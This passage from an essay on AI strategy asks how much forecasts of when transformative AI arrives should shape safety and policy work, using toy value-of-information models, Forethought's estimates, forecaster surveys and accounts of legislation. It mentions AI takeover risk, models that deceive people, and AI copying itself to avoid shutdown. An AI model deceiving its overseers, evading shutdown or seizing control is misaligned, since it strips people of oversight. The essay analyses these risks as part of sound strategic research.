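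Another part of Amodei's case depends only on what current models can do. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to reveal much about how powerful AI goes wrong. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he expects researchers to learn much more from extra time now.

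California's lawsuit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A court can decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen an attack in July 2026 without deciding when AGI will arrive.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. A system with those traits would be illegal whether someone built it in 2027 or 2047. But the bill's supporters may still care about timelines. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in December, and legislators who were confident that superintelligence was 20 years away would probably not have made the bill a priority.

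Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. Such promises could be useful even if transformative AI never arrives.

These responses suggest that people can argue for action without agreeing on an arrival date, but they don't show that forecasts have no influence. People in government had already read *AI 2027* before the attack. In June, Amodei had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing too fast for slow-moving political institutions. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. The Center for American Progress cited both the rapid pace of development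 and the recent incidents when it called for talks between the United States and China.

Neither events nor forecasts have produced strong rules so far. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Sanders–Casar bill has not become law, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. More concretely, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

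This looks like a world between Plans D and C on Greenblatt's scale. Anthropic has let independent evaluators start working inside the company with employee-like access. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI also wants to slow the pace. But Plan C requires a company to be willing to give up its own lead, and a company that would slow down if everyone else did may not be willing to do that.

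Amodei's second essay proposes laws that would make some of these voluntary steps mandatory. The proposals include independent audits and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Legislators could write such a limit without agreeing on the year it would be needed, because it would apply whenever research became too fast. They would still have to decide how urgently to pass it.

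### Why institutions depend on the date

Defenders of timelines can reply that the state of institutions depends partly on the date, because laws, treaties and government careers take years. Predicting when transformative AI will arrive therefore also means predicting how much of this work people will have finished by then.

For example, suppose the world is now in Plan D, and each year there is a 5% chance that governments will make the agreement that Plan A requires. The chance that the agreement will exist by the time AI arrives is 10% if AI arrives in two years and 40% if it arrives in ten. Greenblatt's estimates then imply an overall risk of AI takeover of 41% in the first case and 30% in the second.

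A credible forecast of early arrival could also make governments act faster. If it raised the yearly chance of an agreement from 5% to 20%, the chance of an agreement within two years would be 36%, close to the 40% chance over ten years at the original rate. Whether an early date is bad for institutions therefore depends on whether officials believe the forecast in time to act on it.

A serious incident could have the same effect. The attack on Hugging Face persuaded Amodei partly because it had already happened, an advantage no forecast has. But governments that wait for an incident bad enough to produce a treaty must accept the damage it causes, and the first such incident might be too severe to recover from. A forecast can come earlier, though officials may find it easier to ignore.

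Governments can start preparing before they are willing to sign an agreement. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them. This preparation would be worthwhile across a wide range of timelines, but the design would depend on the time available. Officials who expect transformative AI in two years should base an agreement on what inspectors can already check. If they expect it in ten, they can also invest in better inspection methods, train more inspectors and aim for stricter limits.

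## What an arrival date reveals about the other variables

If an international agreement becomes more likely with each year that governments have to negotiate one, then the arrival date is evidence about which institutions will be in place. Defenders of timelines can argue that the date is also evidence about takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and who builds the first systems. The critics may be right that these variables matter more than the date, but nobody can observe them in advance, and the date could help predict them.

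### Dates and designs

Daniel Paleka made this argument to Wentworth in 2022. He thought that whether AGI is less than 10 years away or 10 to 30 years away is closely related to whether the first dangerous models will resemble current ones. That resemblance affects which research is worth doing. Methods for studying the internals of transformers, for example, might fail completely on another design, for reasons unrelated to deception. Of the interpretability results Anthropic published in 2022, Paleka thought only the work on superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, had a chance of carrying over.

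Wentworth agreed that researchers need to know which design will take off first, and he thought work on timelines was valuable mainly for the evidence it gathers on this. But he wanted forecasters to study the question directly, because he thought the design influences the date and not the other way round.

Adam Jermyn replied that there may be several routes to AGI, and that which one produces it first depends on how fast people move along each. He told Wentworth that if humanity permanently lost the ability to make chips, his timeline would get much longer. He would then expect a different design to come first, because researchers would have time to discover more efficient designs that nobody can build today.

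A simple model shows how both of them can be right. Let T₁ be the year in which current designs would take off if nothing replaced them, and T₂ the year in which some new design would. Then:

arrival date = min(T₁, T₂)

The design with the earlier year takes off first, so T₁ and T₂ determine both the date and the design, and neither the date nor the design causes the other. Wentworth said he would probably accept an argument that T₁ helps determine which design comes first, so he and Jermyn disagree about little.

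The date's value as a clue depends on how often new designs appear. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that a new design overtakes the current one. If current designs would take off in 3 years, there is a 91% chance that they do so before being overtaken. If they would take 20 years, the chance is 54%.

Kokotajlo argues in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that major changes in method will soon follow once automation greatly accelerates AI research. If so, the first AI to take over research might closely resemble today's models, but the superintelligence it designs might not. An early arrival date would then be much more helpful to people trying to keep automated researchers under control than to people trying to align the superintelligence.

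### What a stand-in is worth

To compare the value of learning the date with the value of learning the design, suppose that a research agenda has a value of 10 if the first dangerous systems resemble today's and 0 if they don't, while an alternative has a value of 6 either way. AI is equally likely to arrive soon or later. The chance that the first dangerous systems resemble today's is 0.9 if it arrives soon and 0.5 if it arrives later.

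Without further information, the chance of resemblance is 0.7, so the agenda has an expected value of 7 and is the better choice. Someone who learns that AI will arrive soon keeps to the agenda, since its expected value rises to 9, but switches to the alternative if they learn that AI will arrive later, since the agenda's expected value then falls to 5.

| What the person learns | Expected payoff | Value of learning it |
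|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0 | |
| The date | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| The design | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Both | 8.8 | 1.8 |

Learning the design is worth more than three times as much as learning the date. Once the person knows the design, also knowing the date doesn't improve this choice, as Wentworth would expect. The date could still matter for other choices, such as whether to train new researchers, which takes time.

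Research would not answer either question with certainty. Suppose a forecast of the date is right 75% of the time. After a forecast of "later", the chance of resemblance is 0.6, so the two options tie and the forecast is worth nothing. A study of designs that is right 75% of the time would be worth 0.65. These figures also support Wentworth's view, provided that researchers can study future designs as reliably as they can forecast dates.

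But the date is still useful when the study of designs can be wrong. Someone who had the 75% accurate study would gain about another 0.2 from learning the date. If AI is coming soon, they should stick with the agenda even when the study predicts an unfamiliar design, because the early date makes that prediction more likely to be wrong. The date remains useful evidence about the design for as long as people are unsure of the design, which may be until somebody builds it.

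Studying designs directly also risks helping developers build more capable AI, whereas a published forecast, such as a median of 2035, gives them much less to copy. Thane Ruthenis warned Wentworth that good evidence about which design will take off first would amount to easily checked suggestions for improving AI, which companies could use at once. Ruthenis urged people to be careful with this work but didn't say that nobody should do it.

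### Does an early arrival mean a fast takeoff?

Another commenter, Jack R, asked Wentworth for an example of evidence that would change someone's timeline but not their expectations about takeoff speed. Wentworth answered that some underlying factors affect both, such as the properties of the first design to take off. Wentworth said people should ask about those factors or about takeoff speed itself.

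The AI Futures Project has tried to quantify the link between arrival date and takeoff speed. In its earlier model for *AI 2027*, once AI had taken over AI research, each doubling of the speed-up it provided took about 70% as long as the one before. In the December 2025 version, doubling times shrank at least this quickly in 17% of simulations, counting only improvements in AI's judgment about which experiments to run. The share was 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Such a fast takeoff was therefore about twice as likely with an early date, but still less likely than not.

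Part of this connection is assumed, because the modellers chose to link how quickly AI gets better at coding with how quickly it gets better at choosing experiments. The rest arises because some of the same quantities determine how much AI speeds up research both before and after it takes over.

Kokotajlo isn't sure that even the direction is right. If AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power. The first methods to cross the threshold will probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for sudden improvement. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI arrives early. It warns that a moratorium on large training runs would leave a bigger stock of unused computing power for a later takeoff.

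Forethought expects a later arrival to come with a slower takeoff. AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or producing more of them. Software improvements take effect fastest, and AI will probably automate that work first, so an early takeoff is more likely to rely on them alone. If each increase in intelligence is difficult and expensive, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards.

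Several mechanisms could link a late arrival to takeoff speed, and which one dominates depends on why AI is late. If progress is simply hard, a 2040 arrival suggests a slow takeoff. If researchers lacked one crucial idea while companies kept buying chips, or if a ban kept those chips idle, the same date suggests a fast one. Planners therefore need forecasters to explain the reason for the date as well as give the year.

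Forecasters usually have reasons for their dates, though. To predict when AI will take over research, the AI Futures Project had to estimate how much computing power limits progress and how quickly ideas become harder to find. The same estimates largely determine its takeoff forecast. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, but such work still produces evidence about takeoff, which critics consider more important, even if the date alone is a poor guide to it.

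### Three arrival dates, three worlds

Forethought's January 2026 note describes three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The circumstances differ in each.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading American companies | Probably an American company or government project, possibly China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
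| Takeoff | Rapid and mostly through software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Use of AI before takeoff | Limited outside software | Widespread for about a decade | Deeply integrated into the economy |
| Safety community's resources | Plenty of money, but too little time to spend most of it | More time to train people and build organisations | 20 more years of growth, but perhaps few good uses for the money |
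| Extra time to understand the problem | Almost none | 8 years | 18 years |

The earlier dates in the table may be more informative than the later ones. In an essay for Forethought, Ord expects the same American president, major companies and main technologies if transformative AI arrives in 2028. By 2035, a bursting bubble might have taken out today's leading companies, and China might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Unemployment might have reached double digits and completely changed what voters want from AI regulation.

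Some circumstances change predictably over time, and others change almost at random. Someone who learned that AI would arrive in 2028 could infer a lot about the circumstances at that time. If they learned instead that it would arrive in 2045, they could infer mainly that today's circumstances are a poor guide. They should then be less enthusiastic about plans tailored to present conditions, and Ord adds that they should spend less time following daily news about which company is ahead.

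### Two ways to improve the future

Forethought separates work that prevents an AI takeover from work that makes the future better if people avoid one. In simplified form:

expected value of the future = S × V

S is the chance of avoiding a takeover. V is the value of the future if a takeover is avoided, on a scale where 0 is a future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Raising either one does more good when the other is high.

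For example, suppose that S is 50% if AI research is automated by 2027 and 80% if that happens by 2045. A project that raises V by the same amount in both cases, perhaps by preventing coups, does 1.6 times as much good in the later one. Forethought expects S to be higher at later dates because it expects that more people will have worked on safety and that takeoff will be slower. It therefore tentatively advises people who want to raise V to prepare for dates like 2045.

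The advice is tentative for good reason. People concerned about AI safety now have close ties to the leading companies, and some work there. They would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one, so they might raise V by less if AI arrives late.

S may not rise with the date as reliably as Forethought expects, either. Forethought mentions in its note that current methods might be unusually safe. Today's models learn from human writing and gain a deep understanding of human values, which could make it easier to train them to act on those values. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would not start with that understanding. Superintelligence is most likely to come from current methods if it comes early, so Paleka's clue about designs might suggest that early arrival is less dangerous. Forethought still thinks overall risk is quite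 likely lower at later dates.

### Where the estimates come from

People trying to raise S need to know how V changes with the date. Forethought estimates that V is 30–50% higher if AI research is automated by 2035 than if by 2027, and 55–90% higher than if by 2045.

These figures come from guesses by the note's two authors, Mia and Will. For each date, they estimated the chance of avoiding four problems, assuming that there is no takeover:

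- fewer than 20 people gain control of nearly all the world's resources;
- a war, pandemic or other catastrophe does lasting damage;
- nobody with sufficiently good values has power;
- people settle on bad values too soon, or groups with different values fail to reach good bargains.

They then multiplied the four chances together. Dividing the 2035 guesses by those for the other dates shows how much each problem contributes to the difference in V.

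| Effect on V of avoiding | 2035 compared with 2027: Mia | 2035 compared with 2027: Will | 2035 compared with 2045: Mia | 2035 compared with 2045: Will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | +5% | +8% | +7% | +8% |
| Other catastrophes | −1% | −2% | +1% | +2% |
| Rule by people without good enough values | +14% | +22% | +18% | +42% |
| Bad reflection or failed bargains | +10% | +21% | +38% | +4% |
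| Combined | +31% | +56% | +75% | +62% |

The appendix gives Mia's combined value for 2045 as 0.14, which would make 2035 look 93% better than 2045, but Mia's four guesses multiply to 0.157, which makes it 75% better.

Forethought's summary names extreme concentration of power as the main reason V is lower at early dates. In the appendix, that problem accounts for only 5–8% out of a total difference of 31–56%, and the two problems about values and reflection account for most of the rest. But the categories overlap. Both authors also worry about power ending up with a slightly larger group, such as 100 people, and they count this under values.

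Mia explains that the first row depends on whether one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country can resist it.

| Mia's guesses | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that the United States does | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Risk of extreme concentration of power if China does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
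| Risk of extreme concentration of power if the United States does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Overall risk of extreme concentration of power | 24% | 20% | 25% |

Learning only the arrival date would change an estimate of the overall risk by a few percentage points, because the growing chance of Chinese dominance nearly cancels the falling risk of an American coup. Learning which country will dominate would change it far more, moving the estimate for 2045 from 25% to either 7% or 50%. Critics of the focus on timelines would predict this, since the date affects risk mostly by changing who leads and how fast takeoff is.

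Defenders can point to the top row of the same table, where the chance that China gains a decisive advantage rises from 10% for the earliest arrival date to 50% for the latest. Nobody can know today which country will dominate in 2045, but someone deciding whether to spend ten years building contacts with Chinese researchers could still learn a lot about that question from the arrival date.

None of these numbers is robust. Mia and Will describe several of them as "illegible guesses", and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the highest V at the earliest date. They had expected later dates to look better, and changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much a later date increases China's chance of leading. They think the main lesson is the conceptual point that people choosing a date to prepare for should consider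 V as well as S.

The gap between Mia's and Will's estimates is also much larger than the difference either thinks the arrival date makes. For 2027, Mia puts V at 0.21 and Will puts it at 0.044, mostly because Will gives only a 16% chance that people with good enough values will have power, while Mia gives 57%. This disagreement barely affects which date to prepare for, because Will's estimate of V is lower at all three dates. It matters more for what kind of work to do. If S is 70%, raising V by one percentage point does 3 times as much good as raising S by one point on Mia's figures, and 16 times as much on Will's.

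### How risk estimates vary with the date

Direct estimates of AI risk by AGI arrival date are rarer than estimates of the date itself. In September 2022, Eli Lifland wrote in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) that surveys had covered AI risk and timelines, but none he knew of had covered how the risk depends on the date. He asked readers to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI if AGI arrived in each of five periods. The idea soon became a question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2022).

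The table shows three of the answers from 2022 and the Metaculus forecasts as they stood in November 2025.

| AGI arrives | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Greenblatt | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 95% | 73% | 50% |
| 2025–2029 | 60% | 90% | 53% | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 55% | 75% | 41% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 50% | 28% | 15% |

All four columns fall as the date gets later, but Lifland's estimate drops by only 5 points between the late 2020s and the 2030s, while the Metaculus forecast drops by 22. This difference matters for some decisions. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to race a rival, racing made sense only if the risk without racing was below 20%. On the Metaculus forecasts, the government should race if AGI is due in the 2040s but not if it is due in the 2030s. On Lifland's estimates, it should not race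 at any date, so it doesn't need a timeline to decide.

Lifland explained his small differences by describing three ways things might go well. He gave a 10% chance that alignment turns out to be fairly easy, in which case the date hardly matters. He gave 20% to success through hard technical work, where extra years would help because the field would have time to grow. He gave another 20% to technical work combined with a coordinated slowdown, but he wasn't sure a later date would help there, because the companies leading by then might not care about alignment.

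Respondents' estimates of the risk at any one arrival date differed from each other far more than most respondents' own estimates changed between dates. For arrival between 2025 and 2029, the estimates ran from 3% to 99%. Some of this spread may come from confusion about what counts as AGI, because one reader asked which definition to use and the thread never settled it. But much of it must be disagreement about alignment difficulty and the other variables that critics want people to study.

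Greenblatt's estimates allow a rough comparison of how much the arrival date and political will affect risk. In 2022 he put the risk at 53% for arrival in the late 2020s and 28% for arrival after 2060. In 2025 he put the risk of an AI takeover at 45% if the leading company makes little effort and 7% if countries agree to an enforceable slowdown. He made the estimates three years apart and they concern slightly different events, but they suggest that he thinks political will affects the risk more than the arrival date does.

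### A late arrival and a delay

The Metaculus forecasts estimate the risk in worlds where AGI happens to arrive at a given time, and those worlds differ in other ways as well. The forecasts therefore don't show that delaying AGI from 2028 to 2045 would cut the risk from 50% to 16%.

Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, it will arrive in 2028 with a fast takeoff and a 60% risk of catastrophe. If it is hard, it will arrive in 2045 with a slow takeoff and a 20% risk. A forecaster would correctly report a risk of 60% for arrival in 2028 and 20% for arrival in 2045. Now suppose that AI is easy to build and governments ban it until 2045. When they lift the ban, AI will still be easy to build and takeoff will still be fast, so neither of the forecaster's figures gives the risk. It might fall to 40% because researchers have used the time well, or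 rise above 60% if companies have spent 17 years accumulating chips.

Wentworth's distinction between causes and correlations matters most for people who hope to change when AI arrives, such as governments considering a pause and the campaigners who want one. They need to know what a delay would do to alignment research, stocks of chips and competition between countries. But a student choosing a career can't noticeably change the date. A student who learns that AI will probably arrive in 2045 can reasonably infer, without knowing why it would arrive that late, that China is more likely to be in the lead and that today's interpretability methods may be out of date.

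## Whether timelines get more attention than they deserve

The date when advanced AI arrives can matter a great deal to a student, a funder or a government. People in AI safety could still be spending too much time estimating it, because each new forecast usually adds less than the one before.

The earlier example of someone choosing between technical work, a negotiated slowdown and training researchers can show this. Suppose that every study, whether of the date or of alignment difficulty, costs the same and is right 75% of the time, and that the studies' errors are independent.

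| Forecasts of the date so far | Value of another forecast | Value of a first study of alignment difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| One | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Two | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The first forecast is worth three times as much as a first study of difficulty. After that, the study is worth more than a second forecast, even though the date is as important as before. If the first forecast is "soon", the person gives up on training researchers and has to choose between technical work and the slowdown, and that choice depends on how hard alignment is. Real forecasts would lose value faster than those in the table, because forecasters rely on much of the same evidence and read each other's work.

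### Brundage on diminishing returns

Brundage argued in 2022 that timelines research had already produced most of its benefit. He thought the early work served to inform decisions and to persuade people that AGI was reasonable to think about. By then, surveys had found that AI researchers considered AGI plausible this century. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had taken the idea seriously in a book, many leaders of the field had said similar things in public, and government reports had mentioned AGI without dismissing it. Brundage doubted that slightly more evidence of the same kind would persuade anyone who had ignored all this. He also thought that governments didn't need a consensus to act.

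Brundage relied on his own experience to judge whether forecasts inform decisions. He had worked on AI policy for about ten years, including four at OpenAI, and had seen few cases where more confidence about dates would have helped much once people took AI seriously. He meant the partial confidence that surveys and trend lines can provide. He admitted that he couldn't justify this argument very well, because it rests on a lack of examples. It also rests on one person's experience, and Brundage already had a job at a company building the technology. Forecasts might be more useful to people deciding whether to seek such a job.

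His last argument, which he considered the weakest, was about reputation. Outsiders might think less of the effective altruism movement if its members seemed to prefer speculating about an uncertain date to reducing the risks of existing systems. He thought this argument applied most to people with no special skill in forecasting, and that it should matter only when other considerations were evenly balanced. He accepted that careful work on timelines could improve the movement's reputation, though he hadn't seen that happen much.

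The AI Futures Project's record in 2026 partly supports his view of diminishing returns. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group reported that its model and evidence had noticeably improved but its timelines had shortened only slightly. Its forecasts changed much more in November, after METR measured how fast research at Anthropic was going. New measurements may therefore still be very useful even when further modelling of old ones is not. One defender of timelines models similarly wrote that new frameworks for thinking about the subject are valuable, but conceded that marginal work without one is not very exciting.

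### A subject people enjoy

Elmore suspects that people keep discussing timelines because it feels like a game in which they can have the right answer. She points out that forecasters rarely define their milestones by what people could do before reaching them. She also thinks the subject frightens newcomers without helping them act. In her view, the people she has seen abandon good projects would have been better off knowing about 90% less of the debate.

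Her complaint about milestones doesn't apply to every forecaster. According to a comment under Ord's essay for Forethought, the main purpose of forecasting transformative AI is to learn how soon people need to have their impact, and Ord chose his definition to suit that purpose.

Others have noticed the appeal of forecasting as a game. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that forecasting has proved of little use and still receives money because it has become part of the culture of effective altruism and the related rationalist community. Its author was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year, and so would gain status if people thought forecasting useful. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, an announcement of grants for forecasting, admits to having been somewhat addicted to two forecasting sites.

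Interest in timelines also rises and falls faster than the technology changes. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes excitement in early 2025, scepticism later that year, and a sudden rush of predictions in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent. AI got a little more useful every month throughout this period. Someone who revised their plans with each shift in mood would have changed direction twice in about a year.

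Enjoyment could explain why people keep making forecasts after new ones have become less useful. This doesn't show that forecasts are useless, since people can enjoy useful work.

### How much effort goes into timelines

Brundage did not know how much effort people were putting into timelines, but guessed that they had spent at least dozens of person-years, and possibly hundreds or thousands. He was deliberately vague about how much less work they should do, and said that replies to his post might show there was less of it than he thought.

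Nobody seems to have since published a count that separates timelines from other forecasting. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that forecasting of every kind receives tens of millions of dollars a year and has taken thousands of person-years. Its author later guessed that grants and investments had totaled about $100 million. Those figures include forecasts about elections, wars and everything else people predict on public websites, so they can't show how much money or time went to AI timelines.

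Some forecasting takes little time. The organiser of a 2026 forecasting survey, who commented on the same post, logged 18 hours setting it up and guessed that others had spent 20 to 60 hours between them. The organiser still considered running the survey a borderline decision because its impact was unclear.

Funders have already made some changes. Coefficient Giving, the large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, recently closed its forecasting fund, though the post's author still expected it to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. Critics therefore can't show how much attention timelines get, and can argue only that the next hour or dollar would do more good elsewhere.

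### Dates as a way to persuade people

Ivan Vendrov thinks the next hour of forecasting would be better spent on something else, but he also offered a reason why people had studied timelines so heavily. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, he guessed that many people decide whether to work on AI safety at all based on when they expect AGI. These people far outnumber the alignment researchers choosing between projects. He thought solid, easily understood models showing that AGI could arrive soon had proved a good way to convince them.

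Vendrov and Brundage probably had different audiences in mind. Brundage was thinking of people who had seen the surveys and statements and were still unconvinced, while Vendrov pointed out that most people in the world didn't consider AI safety a pressing problem.

In a 2023 talk, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that people who don't know what the future of AI will look like can hardly be sure that anything they do now will prove valuable. His argument supports forecasting who will build AI and how it will spread at least as much as forecasting when it will arrive.

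Elmore's readers disagreed with her mainly about governments. She had written that people in AI safety had known for at least two years that the danger was too great and too close. tlevin replied that most of the people who might take the most important actions did not share this view, and that well-supported forecasts had already drawn the attention of some of them, including people in government.

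Elmore answered that dates are a poor way to persuade officials or the public, because they cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence behind it. She expects officials to become more receptive once the public is worried. tlevin thought that dates caused panic only occasionally, and that a specific forecast could help people who vaguely felt that nothing could be done. Some models also gave later dates than those discussed at AI companies and San Francisco parties, so they could calm people as well as alarm them.

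Brundage later changed his mind on this point. He still said that many policies were fairly independent of the exact timeline. But he now thought that most policymakers won't act unless they believe a situation is urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. He compared AI to COVID, which arrived after years of warnings about preparing for a pandemic.

Forecasts can also help persuade people, a benefit that the value-of-information formula doesn't capture. An advocate who already knows which law to support may gain nothing by learning when advanced AI will arrive, but could gain a lot if a forecast persuades a legislator to vote for the law this year. The forecast has to be credible to the legislator, but it doesn't have to be precise.

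Companies use dates this way too. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research quoted this advice in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. It was sceptical of the prediction, and called Anthropic the only AI company it knew of with an official timeline.

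Persuading people with dates carries the reputational risk that worried Brundage, because a date can make a forecaster look foolish even when the forecast was reasonable. The title of *AI 2027* led many readers to think its authors expected AGI in that year. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Newspapers including *The Guardian* covered a later change in those medians, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in the coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. People who hope to influence governments therefore have to consider how a forecast will look once journalists shorten it to a single year.

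### Brundage's three tests

In 2022 Brundage named three kinds of evidence that would change his mind about the value of more work on timelines, and some of each has since appeared.

He wanted several examples of people reasonably changing their plans because of timelines research, in ways that the evidence available in 2022 could not have justified. Many people have changed their plans. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, says timelines have had major effects on careers, and that the career advice group 80,000 Hours takes them into account. It is harder to show that the changes were reasonable. Elmore has watched people leave good projects for worse ones, and Ord suspects the field now leans too far towards short timelines.

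The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, which would make those tests useless for measuring further progress. Rosenberg says the foundation told him that this forecast played a role in its decision to fund better tests. That was a sensible response to a forecast about timing, though the forecast concerned test scores and not the arrival of AGI. Rosenberg also says that the institute has influenced AI companies and American security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. One critic pointed out in reply that showing a forecast influenced a decision doesn't show that it improved the decision, and Rosenberg agreed.

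*AI 2027* is the best-known test of whether a timeline can influence powerful people. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it in April 2025 and said they were trying to predict accurately, not to advocate. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The administration later decided to loosen controls on chip sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that superintelligence was about two years away. Vance's interest shows that the scenario reached the White House, but not that it changed policy.

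Its lead author, Kokotajlo, has also addressed Congress. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. He also brought up the attack on Hugging Face and warned that companies that automated their research would have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger. Because the senators heard the forecast and the incident in the same five minutes, nobody can tell which made the stronger impression.

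Controls on chip exports meet Brundage's second test, which asked for realistic policies that should differ substantially between reasonable timelines.

Finally, he wanted examples of timelines research that led naturally to other valuable work. The AI Futures Project provides a good one. After *AI 2027*, its staff spent most of a year on a recommendation instead of a prediction. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040, in a world where it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The staff had to forecast what would happen without government action before they could describe its effects. The group postponed one of its regular timelines updates partly to finish this plan and an article on regulation, so it seems to have considered another forecast less urgent.

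Greenblatt sorted his four plans without using dates, so someone could object that planners don't need to start with a forecast. But *AI 2027* probably brought its authors' plan a much larger audience than it would otherwise have had. The evidence since 2022 is strong on policy examples and on forecasting as a step towards planning, but weaker on whether people who changed their plans because of timelines chose better ones.

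### What 22 people disagreed about

If uncertainty about dates caused most of the disagreement over AI risk, more research on timelines could resolve much of it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, investigated the causes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read, debated and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

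The concerned group and the sceptics barely convinced each other about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants who changed their estimates did not give the arguments as the reason.

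The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if that happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't, because AI would have improved for years without gaining such abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair of participants.

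Many common subjects of timelines research, including the near-term economic effects of AI and its progress on many particular abilities, did not seem to be strong cruxes. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The Hugging Face attack may be close to what the sceptics had in mind. Researchers could now ask the sceptics whether it changed their estimates, to check whether people update as they said they would.

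It isn't surprising that no single question did much to close the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if people knew of a question that would settle most of a disagreement, they would probably already disagree less.

The sceptics and the concerned group gave nearly the same probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

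The two groups therefore disagreed by about four centuries over how long AI would take to displace humanity, but both thought AI would probably surpass people at most mental work this century. They could still have disagreed by decades about when. Their answers fit Cotra's view that people who expect AGI at similar times can expect very different things to follow.

The groups also disagreed less when they considered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about when a disaster would happen. However, the sceptics also expected fewer AI systems to develop goals that could lead to extinction, thought it would remain harder to kill everyone, and had more confidence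 in how society would respond. A better forecast of when AGI will arrive would not resolve those disagreements.

### How informative the popular questions are

In *Conditional Trees*, the institute's other study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) compared questions suggested by experts with ones people were already answering. They asked 21 specialists and three superforecasters in interviews which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters rated some of these, along with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

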